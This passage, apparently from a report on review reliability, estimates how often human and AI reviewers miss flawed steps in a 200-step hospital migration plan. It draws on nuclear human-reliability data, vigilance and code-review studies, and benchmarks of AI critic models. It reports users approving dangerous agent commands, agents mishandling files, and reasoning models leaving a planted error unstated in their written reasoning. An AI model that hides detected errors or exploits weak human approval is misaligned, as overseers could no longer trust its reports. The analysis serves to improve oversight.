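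Time pressure is harder to compare. If the reviewer has barely enough time for each step, SPAR-H raises the rate in the first row from 1% to 10%, the miss rate we have assumed for the hospital. Boring and Gertman note that analysts typically use the decision trees when time is not a limiting factor, so the trees are a poor guide to how often a reviewer who has to finish 200 steps by Friday will miss a flaw.

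### When the specification is wrong

These estimates all assume that the reviewer compares the step with correct information. Kelly and Boring include a case from November 1991 in which two people made a comparison properly and still missed the error. A patient with cancer of the nasal septum was about to have his last radiation treatment. A physicist filling in for the one who had run the earlier sessions picked up another patient's chart by mistake and entered the treatment settings from it. He and a resident physician then checked the machine's printout of those settings against the same chart, so the printout matched.

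As the treatment began, an observer asked how long it would last. The resident said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The resident checked the chart again and realized it was another patient's. The patient's lips had already received an unintended dose of radiation, though he had shown no ill effects by the time investigators visited.

Comparing against the chart could have caught a typing mistake, but not an error in the chart itself. The observer's question worked because the resident already knew roughly how long this patient's treatment should take. The hospital's reviewer could miss an error in the same way. If the specification wrongly says the old weight field is in kilograms, step 118 will match it, and a more careful comparison won't reveal the error. She would do better to look at a few real records and ask whether a six-month-old could weigh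 16 kilograms.

The decision trees partly account for misleading information. When a cue differs from what the procedure leads people to expect, and neither a warning nor specific training prepares them for it, the method sets the chance of error at 10% if their general training should let them recognise the problem, and at 100% if it wouldn't. A miss rate is therefore an average over different kinds of flaws, and reviewers may miss some kinds almost every time.

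### How far to trust the values for plan review

Swain and Guttmann based their probability estimates on nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, the military, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They made only modest claims for the estimates, which they thought adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". A calculation of plan-level assurance needs accurate absolute probabilities, because an error in the miss rate directly affects the length limit.

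The kind of work is a bigger worry. Kelly and Boring describe a widely used distinction between skill-based behaviour, which is nearly automatic; rule-based behaviour, which applies known procedures to familiar situations; and knowledge-based behaviour, which means reasoning through something new. Checking step 118 against a specification is mostly rule-based, and so is the behaviour EPRI built its decision trees for. Deciding whether a hospital should switch its wards over before or after loading past visits is closer to knowledge-based, because the reviewer has to work out what would happen.

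Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) wrote in *INTENT* that risk assessments ordinarily left out errors in decisions of this kind, because they were hard to anticipate and their probability couldn't be estimated from existing data. They proposed a method to fill this gap, and IDHEAS now has categories for understanding and decision-making. But these categories don't provide counts of errors in similar work, and few hospitals carry out enough migrations to learn how often their reviewers misjudge a new plan.

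The values are still a reasonable guide to which conditions make misses more likely and by roughly how much. They also make it hard to defend a claim that a hurried reviewer misses only one flaw in a thousand. But an honest estimate of the miss rate itself for an unfamiliar plan is a wide range.

### The 200-step plan with three miss rates

The table shows what such a range means for the hospital if the flaw rate stays at 1%.

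| Miss rate | Average undetected flaws | Plan-level assurance | Length limit for 90% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 98% | 1,053 steps |
| 10% | 0.2 | 82% | 105 steps |
| 30% | 0.6 | 55% | 35 steps |

In SPAR-H, the estimated miss rate is 1% for a reviewer who is thinking under normal conditions. A reviewer who is hurried or has a badly arranged specification might miss 10% of flawed steps, and 30% is well within Kelly and Boring's range for poor performance. Depending on the miss rate, a plan with all 200 steps approved could be very probably free of flaws, or only slightly more likely than not to be. Until the hospital has measured its own reviewers, 10% seems a more reasonable starting estimate than 1%, because conditions are unlikely to stay good throughout a 200-step review.

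Nuclear analysts avoid estimating error probabilities that don't matter by first assuming a high value, such as 50%, and studying the error in detail only if the result is unacceptable. If the target is a 90% chance that no flaw gets past the reviewer, a 20-step plan with a 1% flaw rate per step meets it even if the reviewer misses half of all flaws. The 200-step plan would have only a 37% chance, so the hospital needs a proper estimate of the reviewer's miss rate.

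The hospital could also estimate the miss rate separately for different parts of the plan. Suppose the reviewer misses 1% of flaws in the 180 steps with a clear specification and 30% in the 20 steps without one. Plan-level assurance is then about 92%. The 20 unclear steps make up a tenth of the plan but account for more than three-quarters of the flaws the hospital should expect to remain after review.

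## Measuring your own reviewers and allowing for decline over a long review

Published error rates give the hospital only a wide range for its miss rate. We have also assumed in every calculation so far that the reviewer is as likely to miss a flaw at step 200 as at step 1, which is probably wrong. People miss more as a task goes on and when there is little to find. To get a better figure than our assumed 10%, the hospital has to measure its own reviewers under conditions close to the real review.

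### Attention over a long review

Psychologists call the decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of it in 1948. His observers watched a pointer step around a clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed roughly one double jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed Mackworth's decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

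The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It's less clear how well this carries over to reviewing a plan, because most of the experiments use brief sights or sounds, while a reviewer can reread a step. Experiments where people judge numbers or other symbols have given less consistent results. Some decline over a long review seems likely, but we can't infer its size from the laboratory figures.

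Researchers also disagree about the cause. A tired observer may be less able to tell targets from non-targets, more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or not looking at all. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of all three in 99 young adults. A commentary on that paper, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people and emphasised reluctance and lapses of attention.

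The cause matters because reluctance and lapses also make false rejections rarer. If the hospital's reviewer queries seven of the first 100 steps and one of the last 100, the later steps may be better written, or she may have stopped objecting. The record doesn't show which, so a falling rejection rate is a reason to have someone reread the later steps.

### The 200-step plan with a tiring reviewer

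When the miss rate changes from step to step, we multiply the separate chances as before, with m₁ for the first step, m₂ for the second and so on.

plan-level assurance = (1 − qm₁)(1 − qm₂) … (1 − qm₂₀₀) ≈ e^(−nq × average m)

Suppose a reviewer's miss rate climbs evenly from 10% to 30% over the plan. The average miss rate is then 20%, which leaves an expected 0.4 undetected flaws in the plan. Assurance is about 67%, compared with 82% for a reviewer who stays at 10%. The length limit for 90% assurance falls from 105 steps to 76.

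Assuming that the reviewer's miss rate rises evenly may be too optimistic. At two minutes a step, 200 steps take nearly seven hours, and the first half hour covers only 15 of them. If the reviewer misses 10% of flaws in those 15 steps and 30% in the rest, assurance is about 57%.

Breaks should help if they work as well as they did in Mackworth's experiments. If the miss rate climbs at the same steady pace but the reviewer recovers fully during a break after every 50 steps, the miss rate rises only from 10% to 15% in each sitting, and assurance is about 78%. Full recovery is an optimistic assumption for a reviewer who returns to the same plan three times in a day.

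### When flaws are rare

A reviewer can also miss more flaws simply because flaws are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*.

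Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast screening service, where fewer than 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when half of the cases had cancer.

Part of the effect comes from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, largely removed it by letting people correct their last response, though later work with harder images found that people still missed many rare targets. People also seem to adjust how readily they report a target. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment in which targets appeared on 2% to 36% of trials, and both correct detections and false alarms rose as targets became more common.

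This affects the claim that only the product of flaw rate and miss rate matters. The arithmetic still holds, but the two rates may not be independent. In the tool search, the share of images containing a target fell 50-fold, from 50% to 1%, but the share containing a missed target fell only about 12-fold, from 3.5% to 0.3%.

A better planner is therefore still worth having, but it may help less than the formula suggests. If the hospital's planner cut the flaw rate from 1% to 0.1% and the reviewer still missed 10% of flaws, assurance would rise from 82% to 98%. If her miss rate tripled to 30% because she so rarely found a flaw, assurance would rise only to 94%.

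### Large changes and late files in code review

Code review is closer to plan review than watching a clock is. Jason Cohen of SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco in 2006. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes, and Cohen advised keeping a review below 200 lines and never above 400. But he could count only the defects that reviewers found, so his figures don't give a miss rate. Large changes may contain a lot of routine code, with fewer defects per line to begin with.

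*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about order. In 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects on GitHub, files shown earlier drew more comments than files shown later, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the number of lines added. They then planted two defects in a change, in separate files, and swapped the positions of those files for half of their 106 participants. Position made no difference to whether participants found one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last.

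Reviewers can check the steps of the hospital's plan in any order, even though the hospital has to carry them out in sequence. Retiring the old system is the last step and one of the hardest to undo. A reviewer who always starts at step 1 will reach it when she is most tired.

### People approving the actions of AI agents

AI companies have published much more about how often users approve an agent's actions than about how often users should have refused. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and a few months later it reported 97%. But even a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users miss harmful requests unless more than 3% of requests are harmful.

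Many users don't look at the prompts at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to work, but automatic approval has a 100% miss rate as a check before the action, and an interruption can come too late if the action can't be undone.

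Reviewers also miss problems when the approval request leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

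Researchers can measure misses directly only if they know which actions are bad. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic therefore replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands and so missed about 86%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the hospital's reviewer also missed 86% of bad steps, the 200-step plan would have 18% assurance, compared with 13% without review, and the length limit for 90% assurance would be 12 steps.

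This is a large study, but the setting may well have made people careless. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 82.2% of surveyed software practitioners were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The decline over the session is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

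Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a lower miss rate in a simulated day of errands. Thirty-four people approved or denied each of an assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved 40% of these overreaching actions and 94% of the actions the task required. The 40% depends partly on what counts as a miss. One of the seven actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved and some probably wanted. Without that action, the miss rate is 32%.

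Yan's participants had little chance to tire, since they spent about two and a half minutes on their decisions, and bad actions were far from rare. They still approved roughly a third of them. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. Another group set rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. (Their rules had already blocked some of the actions, so the groups weren't judging quite the same set.)

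When people check finished work, how often they miss a flaw depends heavily on the flaw. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases (61%). They fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%.

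Recent experience seemed to matter too. When the hidden defect came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This suggests that people don't stay alert for long after seeing a failure, but the second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Asking reviewers how confident they are won't reveal the errors they miss. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a clearer display of an agent's assumptions to help them check its answers. People found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

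Time is a slightly better clue. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect after finding it, so the hospital shouldn't assume that doubling review time would have the same effect.

### Planting known flaws

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to show the reviewer known flaws and count how many she approves. Airports do this continuously with *threat image projection*. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and whether she caught it.

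At the hospital, someone other than the reviewer would plant faults in a few sound steps and keep a list of the changes. The faults would resemble those in past plans, such as a missing unit conversion. If the reviewer approves x of the s planted faults, her estimated miss rate is x/s. Someone must then restore every altered step before the plan is carried out, including the ones she caught.

Testing a reviewer on only a few planted flaws gives a very uncertain miss rate. If the reviewer misses 2 of 20, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. For the 200-step plan, assurance could then be anywhere from 98% to 53%. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could still have a miss rate of 14%. With 10 misses out of 100, the interval narrows to between 5% and 18%.

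Planting 20 flaws in one plan would also make the reviewer look better than she is in ordinary work. The flaw rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and in the tool-search figures people missed targets about half as often when they were that common. Planting two flaws in each of ten plans would affect her performance less, but the hospital would wait longer for the result.

The planted flaws also have to be as hard to see as real ones. Whoever writes them will tend to choose flaws that are easy to think of, and a reviewer is likely to catch those. The hospital can't plant the flaws that worry it most, because nobody has thought of them.

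Planting flaws may itself improve the review, because reviewers have something to find and get feedback on how they did. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received regular feedback during an 18-minute task lost much less of their ability to tell targets from non-targets than people who received none. This is a good reason to keep planting flaws, but the measured miss rate applies only to reviews with planted flaws and feedback, and it may rise if the hospital stops doing this.

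### Comparing what two reviewers found

The hospital can also estimate the miss rate from real flaws instead of planted ones by having two people review the same plans separately. Biologists use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch, mark and release some, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds *a* flaws, reviewer B finds *b*, and *c* of the flaws are on both lists. A found *c* of the *b* flaws that B found, so A's catch rate is about *c*/*b*. If A catches the same share of all flaws, the total number of flaws is about *a* × *b*/*c*.

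N = a × b / c

A typical plan has only two flaws, so the hospital would have to pool several plans. Suppose that over ten plans reviewer A finds 16 flaws, reviewer B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 16 × 15 / 12 = 20. Together they found 19 different flaws, so about one remains undetected. A missed 3 of the 15 flaws B found, a miss rate of 20%, and B missed 4 of the 16 A found, a miss rate of 25%.

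These estimates are also rough. A's rate is based on 15 flaws and has a 95% interval of about 4% to 48%. If the lists have no flaw in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no total.

The method assumes that A is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not B found it. Usually A is more likely to find the flaws that B found, because some flaws are obvious and others are subtle. Both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones, so the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. If the ten plans also contained ten flaws that neither reviewer could have seen, the estimate would still be 20 when the true total was 30. The estimate also comes out too low when reviewers compare notes.

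False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If three of the flaws that only A reported were sound steps, the correct calculation is 13 × 15 / 12, or about 16, so the hospital would have overestimated the total by about four. Someone has to confirm each reported flaw before counting it, and decide whether two differently worded objections describe the same fault.

### Working back from the flaws found

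Once the hospital has a miss rate, m, it can estimate how many flaws a single reviewer missed. If there were F flaws, she found k = F(1 − m) of them and missed F × m.

flaws missed = k × m / (1 − m)

Suppose she has found 18 real flaws in ten 200-step plans. The table shows how the answer depends on her miss rate.

| Miss rate | Flaws missed in ten plans | Assurance for each plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 82% |
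| 20% | 4.5 | 64% |
| 30% | 7.7 | 46% |
| 50% | 18 | 17% |

As the miss rate rises, assurance falls faster here than it would with a fixed flaw rate, because the planner's estimated flaw rate rises too. If a reviewer found 18 flaws and missed half, the plans contained about 36. An error in the miss rate therefore affects both the estimated number of flaws and the share that went undetected. If the hospital estimates a 10% miss rate from planted flaws that were easy to find, but the real rate is 30%, it will expect two undetected flaws instead of nearly eight.

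The count k must include only real flaws. With a 3% false rejection rate, most of the steps the hospital's reviewer sends back are sound, and counting them all would make the plans look several times worse than they are.

The formula is least useful for a single plan with no rejections. If k is zero, it gives zero missed flaws whatever the miss rate, even for a reviewer who approved all 200 steps without reading them. In that case, the hospital should take the flaw rate from the same planner's earlier plans and use nqm instead. If that rate is 1% and the reviewer misses 30% of flaws, the hospital should expect 0.6 undetected flaws in the 200 steps she approved.

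## Using AI models to find flawed steps in long reasoning and action records

The hospital could also give its 200 steps to an AI model to review. A model doesn't get bored at step 150, and researchers can test it on thousands of steps in which experts have already marked the errors. Most of these tests use records of what other AI systems wrote or did, such as mathematical solutions or agent logs. Reviewing these records is similar to reviewing a plan, because the model has to read a long series of steps that mostly look reasonable and find the wrong ones.

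### Critic models and process reward models

A *critic model* is usually a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a reviewer. It reads the problem and the whole chain of steps, then flags parts of the chain as faulty, normally with reasons. A *process reward model* is trained to score each step in order, and steps that score below a chosen threshold are flagged.

Developers use process reward models largely to train reasoning systems and to choose between candidate answers, which affects what the scores mean. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out that these models measure whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. A reasoning system can recover from a mistake later, but a fixed plan can't, so the score could be too high for a flawed step like 118.

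Researchers usually report three figures for either kind of reviewer. *Recall* is the share of flawed steps that the reviewer flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are flawed. *F1* combines the two and is high only when both are high.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a chain has ten flawed steps, and a critic flags twelve steps, six of which are flawed. The critic's recall is 60%, its precision is 50%, and its F1 is about 55%.

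### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of reviewer on DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long reasoning chains. Three AI models wrote the chains while working on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average chain was about 4,400 tokens long, and the longest had more than 13,000. Single steps were often too small to be worth judging, so the researchers used GPT-4 to group them into sections that each covered one sub-task. Chains had 2 to 53 sections, with an average of 16. People with postgraduate degrees then marked the sections that contained errors.

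The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the flawed sections (its recall), but only 37% of the sections it flagged were flawed (its precision). Its F1 was 41%, which differs from the F1 calculated from those two percentages because He and colleagues calculated F1 for each chain and then averaged. The best process reward model had a recall of 30%, a precision of 35% and an F1 of 29%. A version about ten times larger did slightly worse. Models that reason at length before answering had no advantage as critics.

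The process reward models' poor results may be partly due to the threshold the researchers used, which flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 16% of sections, regardless of how many are flawed. The models looked more useful when they only had to rank sections. For the best model, the five lowest-scored sections in each chain included 83% of the flawed ones, counting at most five flawed sections per chain. But five sections are nearly a third of an average chain, so picking five at random would also have caught quite a few.

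Critics did best on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. The performance of process reward models was steadier across lengths, and He and colleagues attribute this to the models scoring one section at a time. That could be right, but their performance was low to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A critic like this might be better at catching a missing unit conversion than a bad decision about when to switch the wards over.

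Newer models have long since replaced every model in this study, so the F1 of 41% does not show how well AI reviewers perform now. Scores on newer tests are much higher, but those tests also use different material.

### Newer models on proofs and agent records

Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. The solutions had 1,860 steps in total, or about nine each, and mathematicians judged 780 of the steps incorrect. The first grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution, or about ten minutes a step, compared with the two minutes a step that our hospital reviewer had.

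GPT-5 flagged 79% of the incorrect steps and wrongly rejected 6% of the correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught 79% but rejected 12% of the correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44%, and the older Llama 3.3 70B caught only 10%. The weaker models missed errors because they approved almost every step, much as people do with permission prompts. A large process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, caught 22%.

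The same process reward model scored 78 on ProcessBench, an earlier test that asks for the first error in solutions to mostly easier problems, but only 37 on the same task with the new solutions. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 58 to 2.5. These scores combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on fully correct ones. A good result on one set of problems can therefore be very weak evidence of how a model will do on harder ones, even when the task has the same format.

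*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to the hospital's plan. It tested 20 models on 1,000 records of AI agents using tools, where a bad step might send a wrong email or delete a needed file. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or harmful. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended thinking, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. When a second group of people relabelled 100 records without seeing any AI suggestions, they agreed with the original labels 84% of the time, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be steps where the right label is debatable.

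We can't turn 81.6% into a miss rate, because it includes correct verdicts on sound steps. Someone who approved every step of the hospital's plan without reading it would be 99% accurate. Fan and colleagues found that models leaned towards approving steps, particularly the neutral ones.

The results for longer records are mixed. Across the four datasets, the average record length ranged from about 4 steps to about 14. From the dataset with the shortest records to the one with the longest, the best model's accuracy on individual steps rose from 76% to 83%, but its accuracy in finding the first error fell from 70% to 64%. The datasets involve very different tasks, from answering questions to serving customers, so length may not explain either change.

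Other researchers start with a failed task and ask a model to work out what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether models could use logs from teams of AI agents to identify the agent and step that caused a failure. Models that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 26% to 35% for those that read step by step. Reading step by step was better for finding the step that caused the failure. This fits the hospital's plan, where a reviewer might need the whole plan to see what a step is for but has to look closely at the step to notice that the units are wrong.

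Finding the flawed step is still much harder than finding the agent responsible, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). On logs from hand-built agent teams, simple screening by a language model found the agent 53% of the time and the step 19% of the time. The paper's own method traces how errors spread. Its step accuracy stayed relatively strong across six bands of log length, though it named the wrong agent more often on some of the longer logs. The hand-built teams supplied the smaller part of the logs, so each band contains few cases. The models also had an advantage over a plan reviewer, because they were told that something had gone wrong.

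### Finding one flaw and finding all of them

If a solution has k separate flaws and a reviewer misses each with probability m, independently, her chances are:

noticing at least one flaw = 1 − m^k

catching the first flaw = 1 − m

catching every flaw = (1 − m)^k

If a solution has three flaws and GPT-5 misses 21% of flaws, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one, a 79% chance of catching the first and a 49% chance of catching all three. Finding the first flaw is easier than finding them all because it takes only one success, and rejecting the whole solution is easier still because catching any flaw is enough. In Pandit and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recognised 94% of the flawed solutions as flawed, though it missed about a fifth of the incorrect steps. The hospital needs every flaw caught, so it should ignore the 94% figure.

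Published scores can seem to contradict this. The best model in Fan and colleagues' test labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of records. Step accuracy is higher partly because it gives credit for each correctly labelled step, including the sound ones. Both benchmarks also count later steps as incorrect if they depend on an earlier error, and these steps are easy to mark once a reviewer has seen the original mistake.

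For the same reason, 21% may understate how often GPT-5 misses an original error. The flawed solutions in Pandit and colleagues' test had about five incorrect steps each, many of which presumably just inherited an earlier mistake. The first step GPT-5 labeled incorrect was the actual first error in about 68% of flawed solutions, so it missed the first error in at most 32%. The true miss rate is probably somewhat lower, because in some of the remaining solutions GPT-5 will have rejected a sound step before reaching the error.

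A reviewer can also notice that something is wrong without knowing what. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five sets of expert-checked answers in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but clearly worse at identifying the error. A planner who is given the wrong explanation may change a sound step and leave the flawed one as it is.

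Mistakes that don't lead to a wrong conclusion seem especially hard to find. Recchia and colleagues included explanations that gave the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. Human programmers identified the fault in only 26% of these, and the models also did badly. The hospital's reviewer also has no wrong final answer to alert her to a mistake, because nobody has carried out the plan yet.

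People aren't necessarily better reviewers than models. In the same study, experts recognised 98% of flawed programs, but a clinician recognised 44% of flawed answers to medical questions. Almost all the models beat the clinician. However, these were early-2025 models, and the researchers had chosen most of the questions because an older model got them wrong.

### Why scores fall on longer chains

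The decline with length on DeltaBench has at least three possible causes. Harder problems tend to produce longer chains, and errors in hard problems are difficult to see. Longer chains may contain more errors, which makes it harder to catch all of them even if the miss rate stays the same. A model may also attend less to each step when the chain is longer.

The hospital would need to respond differently to each cause. If attention is the problem, the hospital can give the model fewer steps at a time. If the steps are simply difficult, this won't help much, and the hospital would do better to find a stronger reviewer. If the plan has too many errors, the hospital needs a more careful planner.

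F1 makes the causes even harder to separate because it depends on how common flaws are. A critic that catches half of all flawed sections and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones has an F1 of 58% if 30% of the sections are flawed, but 42% if only 10% are. F1 could therefore fall on longer chains because a smaller share of their sections is flawed, even if the critic detects flaws equally well.

These causes can't be separated using records from AI systems' ordinary work. In three of the four datasets in Fan and colleagues' study, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, and in all four they contained a larger share of incorrect steps. Difficulty seems to matter by itself. The step accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, was 23 percentage points lower on the harder of the two question-answering datasets, where records averaged about 7 steps instead of 4. A model is unlikely to lose track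 after three extra steps, so the harder questions are a better explanation.

To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to put the same error into chains of different lengths and keep everything else the same. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did half of this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted a single arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Fixing the number and kind of errors in this way would make any effect of length easier to see. The other half is to vary how much a model reads at once, which researchers have done in a controlled experiment that bears on the choice of review unit.

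### Models reviewing their own work

An AI model may be worse at finding errors in the hospital's plan if it wrote the plan itself. He and colleagues found that each of the three models that wrote DeltaBench's chains was worse at finding errors in its own chains than in the others'. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own chains. The models often reconsidered their reasoning while writing, but about two-thirds of these reflections were useless.

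Part of this gap may arise because some models' errors are harder to spot. In Pandit and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini was also more lenient with its own solutions, approving 93% of the correct steps in them and only 85% of those in GPT-5's.

The planted errors give more direct evidence. On school-level problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, they left it in their reasoning and still gave the right final answer. The researchers think the models detect the error internally but don't write this down. That may help with a maths problem, but the hospital's staff would still carry out the uncorrected step. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered in 43% of cases on the same problems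 and 82% on a harder set, so this weakness varies a lot between models.

Training a model as a critic can help, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-14B judged its own answers to competition problems correctly 52% of the time, compared with 81% for a version trained to criticise. But Qwen2.5-14B solved only 14% of the problems, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 86% of the time. The trained critic's comments also barely improved the answers, and it often reached correct verdicts through poor reasoning.

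A different model is therefore a sensible default for reviewing an AI-written plan, although two models can share blind spots too.

### The 200-step plan with an AI reviewer

The table shows what would happen if an AI reviewer missed flaws in the hospital's plan as often as AI reviewers did in these tests, assuming the flaw rate is still 1%.

| Reviewer and test | Miss rate | Plan-level assurance | Length limit for 90% assurance | Sound steps sent back |
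|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Pandit and colleagues) | 21% | 65% | 49 steps | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (He and colleagues) | 43% | 42% | 24 steps | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Pandit and colleagues) | 56% | 32% | 18 steps | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (Pandit and colleagues) | 78% | 21% | 13 steps | 21 |

GPT-4 Turbo ranks above the newer Claude Sonnet 4 only because their scores come from different tests. None of these AI reviewers matches the 10% miss rate we assumed for the hospital's human reviewer, which gives 82% assurance. If GPT-5 missed 32% of flaws, the upper limit of its miss rate for first errors, assurance would be about 52%.

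Precision would change far more than recall. About 91% of the steps that GPT-5 flagged in the mathematical solutions were incorrect, but 42% of all the steps were incorrect. With the same miss rate and false rejection rate, GPT-5 would flag about 13 of the hospital's 200 steps, and only one or two of those would be flawed. The planner would soon get used to false alarms and might dismiss correct warnings too.

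These miss rates are probably too high for the best current models, because AI companies have released stronger ones since these tests. The rates could also be too low for the hospital, because a model that is good at checking proofs may know little about how the hospital stores its records, and it can't check a unit against a specification that nobody has given it.

The hospital can find out by planting flaws, which is much easier with a model than with people. It could take 100 copies of a thoroughly checked plan and plant one flaw in each, so that flaws stay rare. The model would review every copy in a fresh session, with no memory of the others. If the hospital planted the same flaw near the beginning of some copies and near the end of others, it could also find out whether the model misses more flaws as it reads on.

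## Adding a second reviewer when reviewers share blind spots

Suppose a second reviewer, who also misses 10% of flaws, checks the hospital's plan separately, and the planner repairs any step that either reviewer rejects. A flaw stays in the plan only if both reviewers miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to 10% × 10%, or 1%, of flaws. Plan-level assurance then rises from 82% to 98%, and the length limit for 90% assurance rises from 105 steps to 1,053.

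This gain depends on letting either reviewer send a step back. If the planner repaired only the steps that both rejected, 19% of flaws would remain and assurance would fall to 68%, lower than with one reviewer. Letting either reviewer reject a step does create more work, because their false rejections also add up. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, the planner gets about 12 sound steps back, instead of the 6 it would get from one reviewer.

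The 98% also depends on the two reviewers missing different flaws, and they often miss the same ones.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they share. Both might have heard in the same training session that the new system converts weights automatically, so neither objects to the missing conversion in step 118. Of every 100 flaws, five lie in the blind spot, and both reviewers miss these. Each reviewer also misses five of the other 95, but these misses are independent, so on average both reviewers miss only about 0.26 of the 95.

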